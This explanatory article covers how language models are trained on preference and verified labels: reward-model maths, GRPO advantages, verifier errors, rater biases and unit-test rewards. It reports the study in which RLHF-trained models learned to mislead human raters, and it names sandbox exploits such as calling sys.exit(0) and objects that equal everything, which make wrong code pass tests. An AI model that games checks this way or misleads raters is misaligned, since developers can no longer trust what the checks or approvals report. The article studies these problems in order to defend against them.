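# Code execution, citation checks and expert review as sources of training labels for language models

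## Preference labels, verified labels and how each trains a model

Code execution, citation checks and expert review all produce training labels for language models by checking answers. They are an alternative to an older and more common kind of label, which records which of two answers a reader preferred. Both kinds are used in post-training, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers; preference fine-tuning, which uses comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses checks.

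A label is the information about an example that a training procedure uses to determine how to change the model. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The first answer explains what a median is, comments every line and ends with a remark on efficiency. Its code sorts the list into `s` and returns `s[len(s)//2]`. The second answer is a few lines of code with no explanation. Its code sorts the list and returns the middle element if the length is odd, or the average of the two middle elements if it is even. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the first function returns 3, while the second returns the correct median, 2.5.

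Suppose a prompt has two answers, each a function. A person who skims both and picks the more polished one produces a preference label, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a record of which was chosen. A program that runs both functions on [1, 2, 3, 4] and compares the results with the correct answer, 2.5, produces two verified labels, in this case a fail and a pass. The program is the verifier, the general name for whatever issues the verdict, whether a test suite, a judging model or a person.

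A preference label marks one of two answers as better even when both are wrong, whereas a verified label applies to a single answer, so both answers to a prompt can fail or both can pass. A verified label can also be a fraction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) scored programs by the share of unit tests each passed.

The label from a rater who skims the functions accurately records which one the rater liked. The problem arises when the label is used in training as evidence of which function works.

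### From a preference to a reward

Most preference training goes through a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In the usual design, according to Lambert, an extra linear layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) into that number. To fit the numbers to the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

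$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are two answers to the same prompt, $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $i$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are positive numbers standing for the strength of each answer, which nobody observes directly. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to take any value, positive or negative, and the probability then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

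$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ denotes the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

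In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ is the answer the rater rejected, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\phi$ is its adjustable parameters, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model scores the polished median function 1 and the plain one 0. It then predicts that a rater will choose the polished answer with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater runs the code and chooses the plain answer, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as strongly.

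The score predicts which response raters will choose, and the formula has no term for correctness. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models of this kind tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting. The scores also have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between them, and so the loss, unchanged. A high score therefore means that a response is better than the alternatives raters saw, but the response can still be wrong.

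Once the reward model is ready, developers train the policy, meaning the language model they actually want to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers with high scores. The quantity to maximize is the average of

$$r_\phi(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

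where $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common shortcut that needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, so the score comes from the policy's own probabilities. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the smallest model in their openly documented family on more than 270,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o, itself a language model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following,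 honesty and truthfulness. The developers averaged the four grades and used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one. Two of the four criteria concern truth, but GPT-4o graded them only by reading the answers.

### Three uses for a verified label

Suppose the policy generates eight answers to the median prompt, of which three pass a test suite and five fail. Developers can use these eight results in three ways.

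The simplest method, called rejection sampling, is to keep the three accepted answers, discard the rest and fine-tune the policy on what remains. The training step is ordinary imitation, which raises the probability of each successive token of an accepted answer. The verifier only decides which answers enter the dataset. Because the five failures are left out, training does not explicitly discourage the policy from returning `s[len(s)//2]`. In Lambert's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rejection sampling to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. The developers drew answers from the model near the end of a long reinforcement-learning run and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems.

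Developers can make use of the failures by pairing each accepted answer, as $y_c$, with each rejected one, as $y_r$, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs from the single prompt. These pairs have the same format as preference labels and go into the same loss, whether to train a reward model or to run DPO. Lambert points out that a reward model trained on such pairs is still a Bradley-Terry model, although the labels come from a different source. The fifteen pairs are much less useful than fifteen separate comparisons, though, because each accepted answer appears in five of them. Lambert and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary preference data. They expanded a set of 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining the same answers to the same prompts, and the model trained on the larger set was on average no better.

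Pairing passing answers with failing ones discards prompts whose answers all pass or all fail. An outcome reward model can use these prompts because developers train it on single answers to predict the probability that each is correct. A prompt with eight failed answers therefore supplies eight usable labels.

RLVR is the most direct of the three uses because the verifier's verdict is itself the reward. Lambert and colleagues kept the objective above but replaced the reward model's score $r_\phi(x,y)$ with a function $v(x,y)$ that equals 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. For school mathematics problems, the check extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the known solution. The policy generates new answers throughout training, so the verifier must keep checking answers that nobody has seen before. This is more demanding than labelling a fixed dataset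 once, and it favours fast, automatic checks.

*Tülu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in November 2024 and presented the method as a simpler form of earlier ones that bootstrapped a model's reasoning or rewarded code based on the results of running it. DeepSeek-R1 popularized the approach in 2025.

### One group of eight answers under GRPO

A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the training procedure how strongly to move. Passing an easy test is unremarkable and passing a hard one is informative, so the procedure needs a baseline. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the *Tülu 3* team used, train a further network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024, dispenses with that network and compares each answer with the others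 to the same prompt. The advantage of answer $i$, the number that sets the direction and strength of its update, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is now the verifier's reward for the answer, $m$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Three passes and five failures give three rewards of 1 and five of 0, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375. When $k$ of $G$ answers pass, the standard deviation of these rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8 = 0.484$. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. Three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77 (up to rounding), so the advantages sum to zero. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when calculating the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.21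 and −0.72 but makes no substantive difference.

The same arithmetic for other outcomes shows how the signal depends on the difficulty of the prompt:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
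| 8 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

If only one of the eight answers passes, training strongly raises its probability, and if only one fails, training strongly lowers that answer's probability. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and no answer's probability changes. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

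Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the whole update from one prompt equals $s$ times the difference between the average direction that makes the accepted answers more likely and the average direction that makes the rejected ones more likely. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by is therefore also the multiplier on the update, and it is largest when the group splits evenly. Two well-known variants change how the standard deviation affects the update. Dr. GRPO omits the division, which leaves advantages of +0.625 and −0.375 in the example and further weakens the update from lopsided groups. DAPO discards the unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

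Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ answers are correct or all are wrong is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If it solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Using recorded solve rates for about 215,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. A fully accurate verifier can therefore provide no training signal on a large part of a dataset, because the problems are too easy or too hard for the policy at that point in training.

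The verdict also covers the whole answer, so every token receives the same reward, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) states in its formal definition of RLVR. The polished median function sorts the list correctly and goes wrong only in the return statement, but both lines receive −0.77. This should largely even out over many groups, since correct answers sort the list too.

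### Errors, and what "ground truth" means

All of this assumes that the verdicts are right. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). A suite that tests the median function only on lists of odd length will accept `s[len(s)//2]`, which fails on lists of even length. A test that requires `median([0.1, 0.2]) == 0.15` will reject the correct function, because ordinary computer arithmetic returns 0.15000000000000002. In a mathematical example from Plesner and colleagues, a checker that compares text may reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference solution is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal.

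The table shows how a verifier would label 1,000 hypothetical answers, 100 of them right, if it mislabeled 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 90 true positives | 90 false positives |
| **Verifier rejects** | 10 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 90 out of 900. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 10 out of 100. Recall is the share of right answers that it accepts, 90%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. It is only 50% because wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one, so the verifier accepts 90 of each. If the policy improves until half of its answers are right, the same verifier has 450 true positives and 50 false positives, and precision rises to 90%.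 Plesner and colleagues make the same point about their own precision figures, which came from different policies. Precision matters most for rejection sampling, where every false positive becomes an example to imitate. In GRPO, a false positive reverses the sign of an update. If the suite wrongly accepts one of the five failures in the group of eight, that answer's advantage goes from −0.77 to +1.00, and the advantages of the three correct answers drop from +1.29 to +1.00.

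Two verifiers with the same error rate can have very different effects on training, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. A verifier makes random errors when it occasionally fails for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as a server timeout. A test suite with only odd-length inputs makes a systematic error, because it accepts the same faulty shortcut every time the policy writes it, and training can then reinforce that shortcut.

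Using the table's columns requires knowing which answers are actually right. This is the ground truth, the verdict a perfect check would give, and Plesner and colleagues state that no perfect verifier exists in practice. Even the unit tests they use as the error-free reference in their experiments do not prove that a program works on every input. A citation check shows at most that a source supports a claim, and the source may be wrong. Experts overlook things and may disagree about the same answer. Researchers measure a verifier's error rate by comparing it with a more careful check, such as a larger test suite or a panel of specialists, so the reported rate is affected by whatever that check missed.

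### Coverage

Even a verifier that makes no errors can check only some tasks. Gunjal and colleagues write the RLVR reward as a function that returns 1 if an answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. Much advice, analysis and explanation has no known correct answer to match. The *Tülu 3* project aimed to improve knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, chat and safety, but its 29,946 RLVR prompts cover only mathematics and instructions that a short program can verify, such as a limit on length.

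Coverage in the other sense is the part of an answer's quality that the check measures. Tests on the median function check only what it returns, not whether the code is readable or the explanation beside it is true. If someone fixed the return statement, the polished answer would pass with its misleading commentary unchanged. The *Tülu 3* results are at least consistent with training improving mainly what the check measures. In the smallest model, RLVR raised the score on school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, while the safety average, which no verifier in the training mix measured, fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

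## What human raters reward when they cannot check the answer

Raters who skim sometimes choose the worse answer, as with the polished median function. Studies since 2023 suggest that many of these mistakes are systematic, so they would not cancel out over thousands of comparisons as random mistakes largely would. Raters who do not check an answer often favour confident wording, greater length and visible citations, and a reward model fitted to their choices can learn to score those features highly.

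### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides that language models had written. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the prompt also lowered it, but much less.

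In a second experiment, the models received hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the three researchers annotated a sample to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group saw a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |
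| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Write assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.) The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

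The researchers' own annotations are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing for, and the models are now old. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids the first problem by planting one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair of long factual answers. Three annotators then gave their preferences. On average they declared a tie 18% of the time, and 77% of their remaining choices went to the answer without the planted errors. Raters clearly do notice factual errors, but about 19 of every 100 labels favoured the worse answer. The experiment did not vary tone, so it does not show how strongly assertive wording sways raters of newer models.

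### Citations and length in Search Arena

Citations should make an answer easier to check, because a reader can open the sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how citations affect people's preferences on a public website. Users put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer, and they could vote without opening any of the links. Between March and May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from users in 136 countries.

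To separate the effect of citations from the general strength of the models, the researchers added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \beta\,\Delta)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta$ is the normalized difference between their answers in some feature, and $\beta$ is the weight that best fits the votes. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and one answer leads by one normalized unit, its chance of winning rises from 50% to $\sigma(0.209)$, or about 55%.

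The researchers then asked whether the content of the citations mattered. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded over 20,000 cited pages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to split each answer into claims with their sources and to judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

| Feature | Weight $\beta$ | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
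|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | n/a |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra wins as supporting ones. A reward model that reproduced this pattern would reward the policy almost as much for citing an irrelevant link as for citing one that supports the claim.

This result calls for caution because the weights are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. Longer answers contain more claims of every kind, and users liked longer answers, so length may explain part of both weights. A language model also assigned the labels, although human experts validated a subset. Some pages labeled "irrelevant" were loosely related to the claim or fell slightly short of supporting it, and a user who opened one might reasonably have found it useful. The more modest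 reading, that these votes barely distinguish supporting citations from weak ones, seems safe, but the votes do not show how many users were misled.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) limits the finding in a different way. It analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 points more likely to win. A dataset of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training showed the same pattern, and those raters also penalized citations that did not match the reference list.

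The conflict with Search Arena is smaller than it looks, because the two studies counted citations differently. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, so five citations to five different sources score $\log_2 5 = 2.3$, and five citations to the same source score 0. They found a negative effect for extra citations *at a given level of diversity*, whereas Search Arena's count combines quantity and diversity. Still, researchers reading in their own field with the sources at hand evidently did not reward quantity alone. This may be because they had access to the sources, because they had more expertise than the general public, or because the two answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved papers. The data cannot separate these explanations.

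Groups of raters also differ in how much they reward length. In Search Arena, length had a weight of 0.334, larger than that of citations, but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where a long answer has less to offer. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes. Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable when the request is for analysis, but it is more worrying in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the criteria most important for safety.

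Replacing the human rater with a language model does not remove these effects. Hou and colleagues gave the same scientific comparisons to four open models, which could not open the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had. A one-standard-deviation increase in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points when the models judged, compared with 1.8 points when the researchers did. Two of the models also strongly preferred longer answers.

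### Training on approval

Biased labels might still be good enough to train on if raters prefer correct answers often enough. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.

The first task was reading comprehension. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a general site for comparing models. The second task was programming, where a program counted as correct if it passed every test in a suite that averaged 34. The researchers had too few human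 judgments to train a reward model for this task. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the suite.

People then judged the answers the policy gave to 250 questions per task, before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. The ten programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

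| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become less careful. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often.

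Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious challenge to this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the story at all. Without the information needed to answer correctly or a reward for doing so, the policy could improve only how its arguments sounded. In the paper's own runs, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

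Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, using step-by-step reasoning and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. This is strong evidence that the 2024 result does not show what RLHF ordinarily does, but weaker evidence about what caused that result. When they kept the new model but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had in the original setup, so something else they changed also mattered. They re-ran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

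Two parts of the experiment survive fairly well. One is the raters' performance *before* any reinforcement learning. With two options, guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and readers with three minutes for a long passage were wrong 41 to 43% of the time. Faulty training code does not explain that. The other is the programming result, although it is not evidence about preference labels. Passing two easy tests is a verified label with poor coverage, and training on it produced programs that passed simple tests and still failed the full suite. (Chandna and colleagues found truncation here as well, in roughly a third of the prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

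### The case for preference labels

Raters are good at judging much of what a check misses. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored these below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. People can easily see whether an answer is relevant, even though relevance is hard to test for. The same is true of clarity and tone, where the reader's reaction is a large part of what the developer wants to know.

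Preference labels can also be collected for any prompt. Only 19% of the requests in Search Arena asked for a simple fact. Most of the others asked for analysis, recommendations, explanations or creative writing, which may have no answer key. When three experts voted on 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. The experts did not know what the user needed the answer for, so some of the disagreement is not a mistake on either side.

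Comparing two answers is also a good way to collect judgments. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), drawing on earlier work, describes preferences as more consistent between annotators than ratings, though still quite variable. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested comparison on 30 legal tasks. They varied the prompt to generate work at three intended levels of quality, then had practising lawyers either compare two pieces or score each one against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task. Comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The test assumes that the prompts produced the intended differences in quality. Because the raters were lawyers judging legal work, the result is better evidence for comparison as a method than for hurried reading.

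Some of the noise in human ratings is easy to reduce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, so the researchers kept only the strong ones for testing models. Filtering like this, or averaging over several raters, reduces random error but does not help when most raters trust the same confidently worded mistake.

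The usual remedy for systematic error is to give raters more time and better tools. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies had raters judge the same answers with and without the extra help. The researchers who carefully annotated Hosking's ordinary answers found almost five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. But the crowdworkers had Google, and Wen's programmers could run the code and still misjudged 31% of the programs before any reinforcement learning. Help seems to matter only if the rater uses it to check the part that is wrong. A rater who runs both median functions on [1, 2, 3, 4], for example, produces two verified labels before choosing between them, but a dataset that stores only the preference doesn't record whether either function worked.

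## Short programs labelled by unit tests

When a programming task comes with tests, software can record whether each answer passes them, without anyone reading the code. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-known set of such tasks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowdworkers with basic Python skills wrote its 974 tasks, each consisting of a short problem statement, a function that solves the problem (the reference solution) and three tests. The reference solutions average 6.8 lines.

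One task is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its tests are `check(70) == False`, `check(23) == False` and `check(73) == True`, since 73 is 2 × 37 − 1. The prompt includes all three tests.

Some tasks were unclear, such as one that asked for "the number of squares in a rectangle". Austin and colleagues checked and edited 426 tasks by hand. On 100 tasks that appear in both the original and edited sets, their model's score rose from 63% to 79% after the edits, which suggests that the wording or the tests caused many of the earlier failures, rather than the model's inability to write the code.

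### From three tests to a reward

The training software extracts the code from an answer and runs it with the tests. Each test is a Python `assert` statement, which does nothing if its condition is true and raises an error otherwise. In the simplest scheme, an answer scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it returns a wrong value, crashes or runs too long.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the policy writes this:

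```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([-5, 0, -1, 3]) == 0
assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3    # fails: returns 5
```

The first three tests vary the order, length and sign of the numbers, but none of them repeats the largest number. A suite with only these three always accepts the function, which is a systematic error.

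Some developers give partial credit, usually the number or fraction of tests passed. This can reward a program that does very little. In the task about reversed numbers, a function that always returns `False` passes two out of three tests.

GRPO's normalization can also cancel the effect of partial credit. Suppose three of eight answers pass all four tests above and the other five pass three. Partial credit gives rewards of 1 and 0.75 instead of 1 and 0, but the normalized advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77. Partial credit makes a difference when no answer passes all four tests. If two answers pass three tests and six pass only one, all-or-nothing rewards give no signal, while partial credit gives the two better answers an advantage of +1.73. This may help the policy make progress on a hard task, but it also reinforces two programs that do not work.

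Time limits are necessary because a program may loop forever, but they can also cause false negatives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes an MBPP task on which correct but slow programs passed the original tests but timed out on the large inputs of a longer suite.

The software also has to isolate the code, which might delete files, fill the memory or contact other machines. The usual precaution is a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access and with limits on memory and running time. But incorrect code can still be labelled as passing when it runs in a sandbox. Zhang mentions exploits that other researchers have studied, including calls to `sys.exit` and objects that count as equal to everything. A call to `sys.exit(0)` ends the program before the tests run, and software that checks only the exit code will record a pass. An object that equals everything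 satisfies any test that uses `==`. A safer design passes the function's outputs as plain data to a separate process, which compares them with the expected values.

### How EvalPlus generates more tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that automatically extends test suites, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They first applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. For one problem, ChatGPT had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its function passed all the original tests even though it converted the sorted elements to a set, which does not preserve order.

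The same project later produced MBPP+. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of coding models, describes it as a human-verified set of 399 tasks with 35 times as many tests as the original. The version Zhang used has 378 tasks, with an average of 3.1 original tests and 105.4 extra tests per task.

EvalPlus generates a test in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes new inputs meant to expose difficult cases.
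2. A program makes many small changes to these inputs according to their type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, for example, or it removes, repeats or replaces an item in a list.
3. A set of conditions, called a contract, filters out invalid inputs.
4. The reference solution runs on each remaining input, and EvalPlus stores its output as the expected answer.

Repeating the 10 in [10, 4, 7] gives [10, 4, 7, 10]. A correct reference solution, `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, returns 7 for this list, while the faulty function returns 10 and fails. The contract would exclude [5, 5] because it has no second-largest distinct number.

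The expected answers come from running a reference solution, so a mistake in that solution becomes a mistake in the tests. Liu and colleagues found errors in HumanEval's own reference solutions, and Zhang found several in MBPP+. One MBPP+ task is to find the length of the longest run of uppercase letters. Its reference solution overwrites the longest length found so far instead of keeping the maximum, so 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers and a correct program cannot pass the suite. For example, the stored answer for "Aaa" is 0, when it should be 1.

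Other faults are less clear-cut. One task asks programs to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. Its reference solution also applies a condition that the problem statement doesn't mention, and 38 of the task's 111 extra tests reject programs that follow the statement. In another task, the contract requires a whole number, but three inputs are decimals such as 1000000.0, and programs written for whole numbers crash on them. A third task tests whether an empty string counts as a balanced expression, which the statement doesn't specify.

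### Training on three tests or on a hundred

Longer test suites catch more wrong code, but they don't necessarily produce a better policy. Zhang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in two ways on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One arm rewarded answers that passed the original MBPP tests, and the other rewarded answers that passed the extra MBPP+ tests. Both arms used GRPO with groups of eight answers for 400 steps, and Zhang ran each arm with five random seeds. He then repeated the whole experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

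The second arm used the extra tests instead of the original ones, so a program could earn a reward while failing the original tests. Such cases made up only 1.4% of the rewards in that arm across all runs.

Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question, the method and the threshold for success before the relevant data existed. After training, he used the extra tests to measure how often each policy solved 292 tasks kept out of training, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The policy trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. This was within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points, and the results for the other two models were also within it.

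At this scale, the experiment therefore rules out a large average loss from training on the weaker tests, but it does not show that the choice of tests makes no difference. Training raised the pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

A second preregistered result is that an audit done before training predicted quite well which tasks would reward wrong code during training. Zhang sampled 16 answers to each task from the untrained model, ran both test suites on them, and calculated what share of the answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.80 across 216 tasks, and allowing for task difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared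 with 2.1% on the other 173.

This is useful because developers can run the audit before training. Zhang also estimates that repairing the tests for just 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, although in some of those tasks the extra tests are the ones that need repair.

### How many of the false positives were real bugs

In the Qwen runs, 2,821 of the rewarded answers (about 15%) passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Because the extra tests contain mistakes, Zhang classified all 2,821 programs under written rules and found real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5%). The others failed because of a faulty or ambiguous test, an invalid input or a time limit.

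This result is exploratory, because Zhang did not commit to it in advance. The first version of his rules gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as he found more cases where the tests were at fault. By these counts, the original suite had a precision of about 85% if the extra tests are the standard, and about 93% if only confirmed bugs count as errors. Both estimates are rough, and bugs that both suites missed would lower them.

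Further exploratory results suggest why the wrong rewards did little damage. The share of false positives among rewarded answers did not clearly rise during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. If one answer in a group uses `sorted(nums)[-2]`, another uses `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` and both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update does not favour the faulty one. The update favours only wrong code when every passing answer in the group is wrong, which for Qwen happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing answer.

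The main results for the three models were as follows:

| Finding | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and rewarded false positives | Preregistered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on flagged training tasks (points) | Preregistered | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives that were real bugs | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
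| Loss from the weaker tests on flagged tasks kept out of training (points) | Exploratory | 1.60 | −1.39 | positive, inconclusive |

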